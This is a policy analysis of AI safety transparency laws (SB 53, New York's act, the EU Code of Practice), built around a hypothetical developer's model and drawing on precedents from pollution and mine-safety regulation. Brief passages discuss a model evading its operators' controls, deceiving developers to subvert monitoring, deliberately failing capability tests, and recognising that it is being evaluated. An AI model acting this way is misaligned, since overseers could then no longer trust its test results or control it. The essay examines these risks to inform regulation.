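> We tested whether Heron helps biology graduates plan the growth of a dangerous pathogen. Forty volunteers used Heron with its safeguards switched off, and forty used only a search engine. Each had eight hours. Two outside virologists scored the plans out of 100 without knowing who had used Heron. The Heron group averaged 52 and the other group 41, a difference of 11 points (95 per cent confidence interval: 4 to 18). Our framework requires further safeguards if the difference exceeds 15 points. This test did not cover the final version of Heron, which we trained for three more weeks. Our safety committee reviewed these results and approved the release.

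| SB 53 requires a summary of | Thin disclosure | Informative disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Lists the subjects | Describes the volunteers, time limit and comparison |
| Results | No threshold reached | Scores, uncertainty and the threshold |
| Extent of third-party involvement | "Some of the testing" | What the virologists did, and which version they did not test |
| Other steps under the framework | All completed | The committee's review and approval |

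Larkfield could defend the thin version on almost every point, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for a summary and only encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice. The reference to outside experts is the weakest part, since "some" hardly states an extent. The second version would also satisfy SB 53's wording for biological risk, but Larkfield would still have to summarise its other assessments.

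If both versions describe the same test, the thin one might also make readers feel safer than the evidence justifies. They would learn only that Heron "did not reach any threshold", although the confidence interval runs up to 18 points and Heron's true effect may therefore lie above the threshold of 15. SB 53 bars materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Larkfield would argue that its framework compares the average with the threshold and that the average was below it.

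The informative version is less likely to mislead people but gives critics more to attack. They could ask why Larkfield recruited only graduates, or why it released a version that nobody outside the company had tested. A cautious company lawyer might well prefer the thin version. Legislators could make that choice harder with a more specific clause: "For each assessment, the summary shall state what the developer tested, whether safeguards were active, the result and its uncertainty, the threshold applied, and any important limitation known to the developer." Larkfield would still choose the test, so this would remain a disclosure rule.

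### Whether, how, and in how much detail

A drafter can ask a company whether it does something, how it does it, or both. The Assembly committee reads SB 53 as requiring both answers, so Larkfield could simply write that it uses no outside evaluators. A "whether" question suits practices too new for anyone to know what a good version looks like, and the answers are easy to compare across companies. But a company can answer "yes" even if its test is very poor. A "how" question reveals this if the answer is detailed enough.

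New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a more specific framework than California's law does. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the same ten topics, whereas California's must describe how the developer "approaches" them. A company can describe its approach in general principles, but a detailed account of how it handles something should include procedures. The change applies only to the framework. Like California, New York requires "summaries" in the transparency report, so Larkfield's thin disclosure would be no less acceptable there.

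The two states also differ in who can clarify a vague phrase. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules implementing the act. The office may consider requiring further reports or publications, such as having developers send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that California gave its agency no comparable power. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, can adopt regulations that let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but the statute does not authorise it to define an adequate summary. If Larkfield and the attorney general disagree about whether a summary is adequate, a court or the legislature will have to settle it.

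*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines the implementation of SB 53. It lists the amount of detail required in frameworks among the early design choices that will shape California's risk management for years. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

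That purpose suggests requiring enough detail to show legislators who later want to set a standard which tests companies ran, under what conditions, and how the results compared. They would learn almost nothing from Larkfield's thin disclosure, and little more from similar disclosures by ten companies. The legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 prescribes no common format or unit of measurement.

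More detail also has drawbacks. An exact description of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. A company may hesitate to replace an outdated test if it has described the old one in detail and must publicly justify every material change. Standard tables would make results easier to compare, but they would also push companies towards whichever test fits the table, which would bring the disclosure rule closer to prescribing a method. In November 2026 California went further and proposed that the state set mandatory baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

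### What the public does not see

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Larkfield could easily justify redacting the questions in its pathogen test, but would find it harder to justify redacting the 15-point threshold as a trade secret, since a rival would gain little from knowing it.

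The weakness is that the statute does not require Larkfield to send the state the full text when it publishes the redacted version, so officials might not see what was redacted unless a dispute arises. New York's office could make a rule requiring the full text, much as the EU's Code of Practice does.

Some information never reaches the public. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators restricted them to the regulator in the last round of amendments. California also exempts the summaries and incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

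Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it keeps security weaknesses from attackers. But it also prevents outside scientists from pointing out badly designed tests and customers from choosing more careful companies. A rule can require companies to publish their methods, results and thresholds, but give dangerous technical details only to the regulator. This works only if the regulator employs people who can understand those details.

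Employees can also reveal hidden information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the final vote, so an outside tester working at Larkfield has less protection than an employee who does the same job.

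### Release dates, the calendar and internal use

SB 53 requires transparency reports when companies release models. This timing is convenient because companies already test their models and publish system cards then. Customers also have the report when they start using the model.

The drawback of requiring a report before release is that the report may be rushed. Companies hurry to release models, and a release is already complicated. If Larkfield cannot launch Heron until it has published a report, its managers will press the safety staff to finish on time, even if the quality suffers. The researchers best able to investigate Heron may spend the last week writing about it instead. A company may also be tempted to keep its strongest models internal to avoid a heavy reporting requirement at release.

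Release also comes late in a model's development and use. Suppose Larkfield finishes training Heron in January, uses it to write the company's own software, and starts selling it in October. Thieves could steal the weights in February, or Heron could evade its operators' controls in March. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so Larkfield would not have to publish a transparency report until October.

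The confidential summaries partly fill this gap. Large developers must submit them every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that schedule and informs the state, while in New York the office must agree to it. Both states require a summary of "any" assessment, which does not by itself oblige Larkfield to do an assessment. That obligation has to come from Larkfield's framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and which the company must follow.

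A quarterly public report would relieve the pressure of launch dates and could cover unreleased models. But Larkfield might train Heron and start using it the day after a report came out. For the next three months, outsiders would have to treat the results for an older model as evidence about Heron. That is reasonable if abilities grow gradually and the company's safeguards leave a margin for a somewhat stronger model. It would stop being reasonable if progress became much faster, for instance because AI had taken over AI research. Singer and colleagues think California will need to respond to that prospect.

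A legislature could combine the two schedules by requiring a short factual notice at release and a fuller report each quarter. The quarterly report could also cover any unreleased model that is considerably more capable than the company's public models and has been in internal use for longer than a set period. A delay of a few months would protect the company's launch plans and give staff time to write a useful report, but the public would learn about the risk later.

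### Incidents and penalties

Some events are too urgent for either schedule. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and it covers theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is physically injured. If thieves copied Heron's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, Larkfield would not have to report the theft under this heading, even though a warning would be most useful then. The only category that requires no harm is deception by the model. Larkfield must report if Heron deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if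 this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York uses the same definition with a shorter deadline. Once a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, it has 72 hours to report it. Suppose Larkfield's engineers find strong evidence of an incident at noon on 1 March and confirm it on 10 March. New York's deadline is noon on 4 March. California's depends on when Larkfield "discovered" the incident, a word SB 53 does not define. The deadline is 16 March if discovery means finding the evidence, and 25 March if it means confirming the incident.

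In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum was $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it, and might be less than the profit from launching a successful model a week early. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states the penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but doesn't face these penalties.

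### The free-speech limit on compelled disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, so companies can challenge laws that force them to publish or report something. A dispute over children's use of the internet shows why this matters for laws about risk assessment.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess and mitigate the risks to children from services they were likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, kept in place a preliminary injunction against the assessment requirement but lifted other parts of the injunction. The court found that NetChoice was likely to win on this point but did not issue a final ruling on it.

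The court objected that the act made businesses form subjective opinions about the content they hosted, as Tech Policy Press' *Federal Appeals Court Narrows Injunction of California Age-Appropriate Design Code* explains. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. A commentary from the think tank AEI quotes the judges' complaint that California was censoring material indirectly by "delegating the controversial question" of what might harm children to the companies.

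California replied that the reports were confidential and that the act regulated conduct. Business2Community reported that the court rejected both arguments. A legislature therefore cannot assume that a risk assessment is exempt from the First Amendment because only a regulator will read it. This is directly relevant to SB 53's confidential summaries about internal use.

The judges were more comfortable with requiring companies to disclose facts. Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) quotes their discussion of another California privacy law, which makes businesses disclose how many people have asked to see, correct or delete their personal data. The judges called this "purely factual information" and "a far cry" from having to give an opinion on whether a service risks "material detriment to children".

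Officials can check a count of requests against a company's records, and publishing the count doesn't commit the company to a side in a public argument. Stating that a service harms children does commit it, to a contested view that it may not hold. Similarly, it is a fact that volunteers with access to Heron scored 11 points higher on a test, but the claim that Heron poses an intolerable risk of mass casualties is a contested opinion. A state that forced Larkfield to publish its estimate of the probability of human extinction would make the company take a position in the dispute between people like Hubinger and LeCun.

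Most of SB 53 is on the safer side of this line. Larkfield must disclose which thresholds it uses, which assessments it made and what it found, which are all facts about its own conduct. California could add that SB 53 concerns deaths and destruction, whereas the children's code concerned exposure to disfavoured speech. A challenger could answer that deciding whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" requires a prediction, and that one of the covered dangers, expert help with weapons, consists largely of information that a model provides. *NetChoice* does not settle which argument would win. A drafter can reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to report what they measured, what they decided and the reasons they recorded at the time, but not to declare a model safe or dangerous.

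The ruling also raised doubts about other laws. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) found that 18 of 20 state consumer privacy laws require assessments of "high-risk" uses of personal data, and examined what the decision meant for those laws. The children's code returned to the same three judges in a second *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). In March 2026, they again upheld part of a preliminary injunction against the code and lifted the rest.

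SB 53 and New York's act each contain a severability clause, so if a court struck down one duty, the others could survive. These clauses would not protect the acts from a federal law that overrode all state AI regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April 2026 that both acts could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump had ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

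## Writing a rule that fixes the assessment method

Under a disclosure rule, Larkfield chose how many volunteers took its pathogen test, how long they had, and what result would require further safeguards. Under a method rule, the drafter makes those choices and has to settle every detail that could change the result, including some that Larkfield's own staff may never have thought about.

### The parts of a method rule

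A method rule for cyberattacks might read:

> Before release, a developer shall test whether the model can take control of the pumps of a simulated water utility, starting with only the address of the utility's public website. The developer shall use the 30 simulated networks in Schedule 1 and make ten attempts on each. The developer shall turn safeguards off and give the model the software tools in Schedule 2 and eight hours per attempt. The developer shall count every attempt and treat a refusal as a success. If the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 1 per cent or more, the developer shall apply the safeguards in Schedule 3.

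The rule begins with a threat scenario, which sets out who attacks, what they attack and what they have to start with. Giving the attackers an employee's password, for example, would make the task much easier and might reverse the test's result. Drafters can describe attackers quite precisely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines one type as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with no existing access to the target. Signatories use this definition to protect their models from theft, but a regulator could write a similar one for tests of misuse.

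The drafter must also decide how to score refusals. Even with its safeguards off, a model may refuse to attack anything, and the testers then don't know whether it could have succeeded. OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested its model GPT-6 Astra, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). That could overstate what the model can do, but counting refusals as failures could understate it, because a criminal might later find a way to persuade the model to attack.

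The tools and time in the sample rule are part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. Testers can also improve the instructions, allow more computing power or train the model further for the task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that small differences in prompting can change results considerably, and that companies may test a model with fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' practices with the EU Code, includes an example of "pass@5" scoring, which credits a model if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in ten would score 10 per cent on single attempts and 41 per cent on pass@5.

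The last sentence of the sample rule turns the result into a decision. Companies rarely explain this step fully. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks often didn't explain why the company had chosen a threshold or how a test result translated into likelihood and severity. Larkfield released Heron because the average difference in its pathogen test was below the threshold of 15 points. A rule requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below 15 would have blocked the release, because the interval ran up to 18.

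### How many attempts are enough

Suppose Heron makes 60 attempts to reach the pumps and fails every time. Its true success rate may still be above zero, because a model that rarely succeeds can easily fail 60 times in a row. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 60 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9 per cent.

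If no attempt succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. A rule that requires a bound below 1 per cent therefore requires about 300 attempts without a success (the exact minimum is 299).

| Attempts, all failures | 95 per cent upper bound | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9 per cent | 55 per cent |
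| 100 | 3.0 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 300 | 0.99 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent |

Suppose Larkfield licenses Heron to another developer, Marlow, and both companies test it before release. Larkfield's framework treats a model as safe if it fails all 60 attempts, while Marlow's requires the upper bound on the model's success rate to be below 1 per cent. Heron fails all 60 attempts in each company's test, which gives an upper bound of 4.9 per cent. Larkfield therefore clears Heron and Marlow does not, even though both companies are honest and have calculated correctly.

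Marlow would have to run about 240 more attempts, and one of them might succeed. If Heron's true success rate is 1 per cent, it will probably fail all of 60 attempts but almost certainly succeed at least once in 300. A company that hopes for a clean result therefore has a reason to run a small test, and readers learn very little from a disclosure that reports "no successes" without the number of attempts.

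A strict rule also fails some models that meet the limit. If Heron's true rate were 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 attempts without a success. A single success in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. A drafter who wanted fewer false alarms could require 473 attempts and allow one success, which would also keep the bound below 1 per cent.

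Larkfield could also repeat the 60-attempt test and report only the best run. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of having no successes in one run. Over ten runs, the chance that at least one has no successes rises to 38 per cent. The sample rule prevents this by requiring the developer to count every attempt.

A bound covers only the tasks that the developer tested, however many attempts it rests on, so this result doesn't apply to hospitals or power stations. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the simulated networks are a fair sample of the ones attackers would meet. Three hundred attempts on one network would reveal little about any other. The sample rule spreads them over 30 networks, but the ten attempts on each network will probably have similar results, so the formula understates the real uncertainty.

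The bound also applies to a single attempt. If Heron succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a gang that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A single sample size for every kind of test would be trivial to meet for some tests and impractical for others, because developers can repeat simulated attacks fairly cheaply but volunteers are expensive. In Larkfield's pathogen study, two groups of 40 produced an interval that extended seven points either side of the average difference of 11 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many people, or 320 volunteers. If the average difference stayed the same, the interval would then run from 7.5 to 14.5, just below the threshold.

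### Fixed steps and open methods in the EU Code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code falls between a disclosure rule and a method rule. Signatories must follow a set sequence of steps, at least before they put a model on the market, but they mostly choose how to carry them out.

| Step | What signatories must do | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Always include mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other risks to add, and how many scenarios to write |
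| Test the model | Run valid, reproducible tests, including open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour | The tests, such as question sets, simulations or studies with volunteers |
| Draw out its abilities | At least match the relevant attackers' skill and the tools that users are expected to have | The techniques |
| Model the risk | Work out how each scenario could lead to harm | The modelling method |
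| Bring in outsiders | Use qualified independent evaluators, with narrow exceptions | Which evaluators, and how much access is "adequate" |
| Report to the AI Office | Send all relevant results, the scoring method and at least five random samples from each test | How to justify the decision to proceed |

Much of the Code depends on the phrase "state of the art". Signatories' tests and risk models must reach at least that level, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as best at the time. The requirement therefore rises as testing improves, without anyone amending the text. But companies largely determine what counts as best practice, and the AI Office would have to show that Larkfield's test had fallen behind before it could object.

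A few details in the Code come closer to a method rule. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, so Larkfield would struggle to defend a test that its staff had designed, run and analysed in a week. The Code still leaves most choices to the company. Even METR's (2025) template for companies that follow the Code combines example wording with placeholders for them to fill in.

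The Code is far more specific about protecting models from theft. It lists measures including multi-factor authentication and, where appropriate, encryption of the model's weights with at least 256-bit security. A signatory can depart from the list only if it achieves the same objective in another way. The drafters could be this specific because computer security is an older field with many accepted measures. They had no equivalent list of accepted tests for whether a model helps people make weapons.

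The Code also uses presumptions of compliance, which would suit tests well. Signatories must define clearly who in the company manages risk, and the Code presumes that they have done so if they adopt a detailed arrangement in which, for example, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, adds a checklist for this measure. A regulator could likewise presume that a developer had tested a model properly if it ran a listed test with 300 attempts, and require a developer that preferred a different test to justify that choice.

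### The Code's legal force in late 2026

A company that doesn't sign the voluntary Code can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Martino Lena describes signing as creating a presumption of compliance, but the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. Larkfield could therefore follow every step in the Code and still face an investigation.

The AI Act duties underlying the Code are compulsory, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before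 2 August 2025 comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about safety incidents and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

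Open wording takes more work to enforce. To decide whether Larkfield's test was "state of the art", officials need to know what the best laboratories were doing that month. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers were about to take effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The case for fixed methods

An official can read Larkfield's logs to check whether it made 300 attempts on 30 listed networks. If it made only 60, it has broken the rule, and nobody needs to debate the science. The company also knows before launch what it has to do, whereas it might learn what "state of the art" means only after a dispute.

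A fixed method also stops companies from choosing lenient tests, which they can do without being dishonest. Larkfield's staff might reasonably choose 60 attempts because each costs money, eight hours because the launch is close, and simple tools because they already have them. Each choice lowers the chance of seeing a success, and the person who approves the release may never see all three together.

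Fixed methods also make companies' results comparable. Martino Lena argues that the EU's AI Office enforces definitions that differ between providers and are hard to compare. Scores are also hard to compare when test setups differ. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. It scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard one would rank Astra higher, although Fable scored higher when both used the standard setup.

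The same scores also show a weakness of fixed methods. The standard setup made the comparison fair, but Astra scored almost 30 points higher with better support. For a dangerous ability, the higher figure matters more, because a determined attacker would also adapt the setup to the model. A regulator could require one result from a common setup to compare companies, and another from the developer's best effort to decide whether to release the model.

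### How tests expire

The main argument against method rules is that tests go out of date faster than laws. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it and frontier models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If a legislature had written "a score above 60 is high risk" that month, Astra and Fable would have scored above that threshold by November, even on the standard setup. International standards bodies work much more slowly. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and that its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, takes three to twelve.

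ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning, which is not dangerous in itself, but models could reach near-top scores on a test of dangerous skills just as quickly. Once every new model does, the rule classifies them all as high risk and the test no longer shows which are more dangerous. This errs on the side of caution, but it could burden harmless models if the test was a poor proxy for danger.

Other faults are less safe. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known set of software problems that measures how well models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI judged that it was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which tends to inflate their scores. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. If the water-utility test wrongly rejected successful attempts too, Heron might seize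 the pumps and still be marked as failing, and Larkfield could legally release it.

A model may also realise that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The finding doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it may have guessed that it was being tested.

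That finding counts against relying on any test, including those that companies choose for themselves. It is probably a bigger problem for a fixed public test, which models might recognise from descriptions in their training data. A company can otherwise drop a test that models recognise, but a method rule would require it to keep using the test until officials changed the rule. In the meantime, the company could cite its passing score as proof that it had complied with the law.

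### Prescribing evidence instead of tests

A regulator can avoid some of this by fixing how strong the evidence must be and leaving the choice of test to the developer. The water-utility rule might then read:

> A developer must show with 95 per cent confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts at a representative set of tasks from the threat scenario. The tasks must not have appeared in the model's training data. The developer must give the model at least the tools and time that the attackers in the scenario would have, and must report every attempt.

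Larkfield could replace an outdated network with a better one without waiting for new legislation, but it could not stop at 60 attempts. Its results would be harder to compare with Marlow's, since the two might use different networks. Both companies would still have to meet the same limit with the same confidence, so the disagreement over 60 clean attempts could not arise.

The EU Code contains a looser version of this idea. Signatories' tests must have internal validity, meaning results that are as accurate as scientifically possible and free from methodological flaws. The Code's glossary lists ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, measuring statistical power, keeping test material out of the training data and repeating tests under different conditions. It gives no minimum sample size or confidence level, so Larkfield could still argue that 60 attempts were enough.

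The Code also deals with outdated tests more directly than a fixed schedule of tests could. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Those grounds can include a material improvement in testing methods, so a developer cannot rely indefinitely on a result from an obsolete test.

Evidence standards leave two serious problems. Someone still has to decide whether a set of tasks is representative, which will be much harder for an official to check than a list of 30 networks. Statistics also cannot show whether the model performed as well as it could. If Heron deliberately failed 300 times, the upper bound would be the same 0.99 per cent as for a model that could not do the task at all. The Code requires techniques that minimise the risk of such deception, but leaves the choice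 of technique to the company.

Martino Lena thinks it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. Lena's more modest proposal is that the regulator publish a list of the points in a model's life at which a company must make a value judgement, such as how to score refusals. Each company would have to explain its choice at every point, but could make any choice. Officials could then see which companies were consistent outliers. This would be a more detailed disclosure rule, so Larkfield could still make only 60 attempts if it explained why.

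### Where experts have not agreed on methods

According to the 2026 survey *Open Problems*, specialists have not agreed on how to keep tests valid and reproducible as models improve, how far test results support conclusions about real-world harm, or how to judge the effectiveness of safeguards that have little record of use. Outside evaluations are becoming more common, but there is little consensus on how evaluators should conduct them, what they should cover, or how companies should disclose and act on the findings.

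The EU's AI Office is still collecting advice on some of these questions. It held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and summarised it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also invited experts, through the Commission's *Call for participants*, to a workshop on how to evaluate the most capable models.

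These gaps affect some parts of a method rule more than others. The arithmetic that links 300 clean attempts to a bound of 1 per cent is settled, so a regulator can already require companies to state a confidence level and count every attempt. The regulator has much less basis for writing one biological test into law.

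## What similar rules achieved in other industries

SB 53 and the EU Code are too new for anyone to know whether they have made AI safer. Governments have imposed similar duties on factories, mines, employers and banks for longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. Some firms cut pollution or injuries, but others published little or nothing, and it was often hard to tell whether they had broken the law.

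### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

The best evidence on compulsory planning comes from American states. During the 1990s, fourteen of them required manufacturers to plan how to prevent pollution and to report publicly on their progress. The states did not prescribe how to cut pollution or by how much. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those covered by the new laws with those elsewhere, before and after the states adopted them.

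Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30 per cent more than other plants did, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final grant report. These plants were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. The advantage seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because managers found the cheapest savings in their first few plans.

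Bennear controlled for other differences between states, such as residents' concern for the environment. But states chose whether to adopt these laws, and those whose factories were already improving may have been more willing to adopt them. Plants also had to report their progress publicly, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of public reporting. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, which examined federal and state pollution-prevention programmes, estimates a smaller reduction from the state programmes, of 11 to 15 per cent.

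The plants also supplied the figures themselves. Since the late 1980s, the federal Toxics Release Inventory has required large factories to publish their annual releases of certain chemicals, but only for each chemical they use above a threshold amount. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first, and its use of the second drops just below the threshold, so it stops reporting the second. Its published total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495, although it may still be releasing 995.

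Stavins and Miller's team looked for this in Massachusetts, where firms must also report how much of each chemical they use. Up to 40 per cent of the apparent fall in the state's releases may have come from plants that dropped below a threshold. If plants in the fourteen states dropped below thresholds more often than plants elsewhere, some of Bennear's 30 per cent reflects a change in reporting rather than pollution. AI laws also have thresholds, so Larkfield could stop training a model just short of 10^26 operations and owe the public no transparency report on it.

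The inventory's effects were less clear when researchers studied it in isolation. Reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent after it began, but chlorine plants that had to report were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner equipment or to close. Cleaner technology spread mostly because companies built new plants and shut old ones. Regulation contributed by reducing demand for chlorine from industries that used it.

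Stavins and Miller's model supports planning rules under much the same conditions as Coglianese and Lazer did, and adds another that fits frontier AI, uncertainty about the size of the risk. But the model also assumes that more planning leads to less risk. In a factory the connection is fairly direct, because an engineer who traces where a solvent goes will often find a way to use less of it, which saves money. Larkfield's staff might plan just as carefully against a biological attack but find only safeguards that cost money and annoy customers, which would leave the company with no commercial reason to carry out the plan.

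In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash reviewed a wider range of such efforts by governments and companies. They concluded that these strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental policy.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Requiring companies to publish facts about themselves can change what they do, even when those facts are already public. America's mine-safety regulator posts mines' safety records on its website. In 2010, after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to also include these records in their financial reports.

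*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to disclose safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. The mines covered by the rule had 11 per cent fewer safety citations and 13 per cent fewer injuries relative to the others, but their labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent.

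The likely explanation is that more people noticed the information once it appeared in financial reports, which are read by investors who would never visit the regulator's website. Christensen and colleagues found signs that pressure from the stock market played a part. The explosion might have made owners more careful even without the rule, but it also alarmed owners the rule didn't cover, so comparing the two groups should remove much of that effect. Some of it may remain, because the mine belonged to a listed company and the scandal may have affected other listed companies more.

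This worked in mining because government inspectors write the citations and mines have enough injuries each year for investors to compare owners. AI lacks both conditions. At Larkfield, for instance, the company's own staff choose the tests and report the results. A legislature could still put safety disclosures in financial reports, as the mining rule does, by requiring listed AI developers to report safety incidents and breaches of their own frameworks there.

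That would help only as far as investors expect to lose money from a dangerous model. Like Larkfield, they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe, so they would press managers less than the danger justified.

### Duties to report without a duty to act

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a planned ski resort in Washington State challenged its Forest Service permit, partly because the resort threatened a herd of mule deer.

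The Supreme Court ruled that the Forest Service had to discuss ways to limit the damage but did not need a finished plan. The justices wrote that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency could therefore approve a resort after reporting that it would drive away most of the deer.

The opponents also wanted a worst-case analysis, which federal rules had required until 1986. Officials then replaced that requirement with a duty to discuss foreseeable effects, including unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported them, and the court accepted the change. Critics of the old rule thought it encouraged endless speculation, but the new one let an agency leave out a disaster because the evidence for it was thin. Anyone defining a "foreseeable and material" risk from AI also has to choose whether to require credible evidence, which is thin for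 most AI catastrophes.

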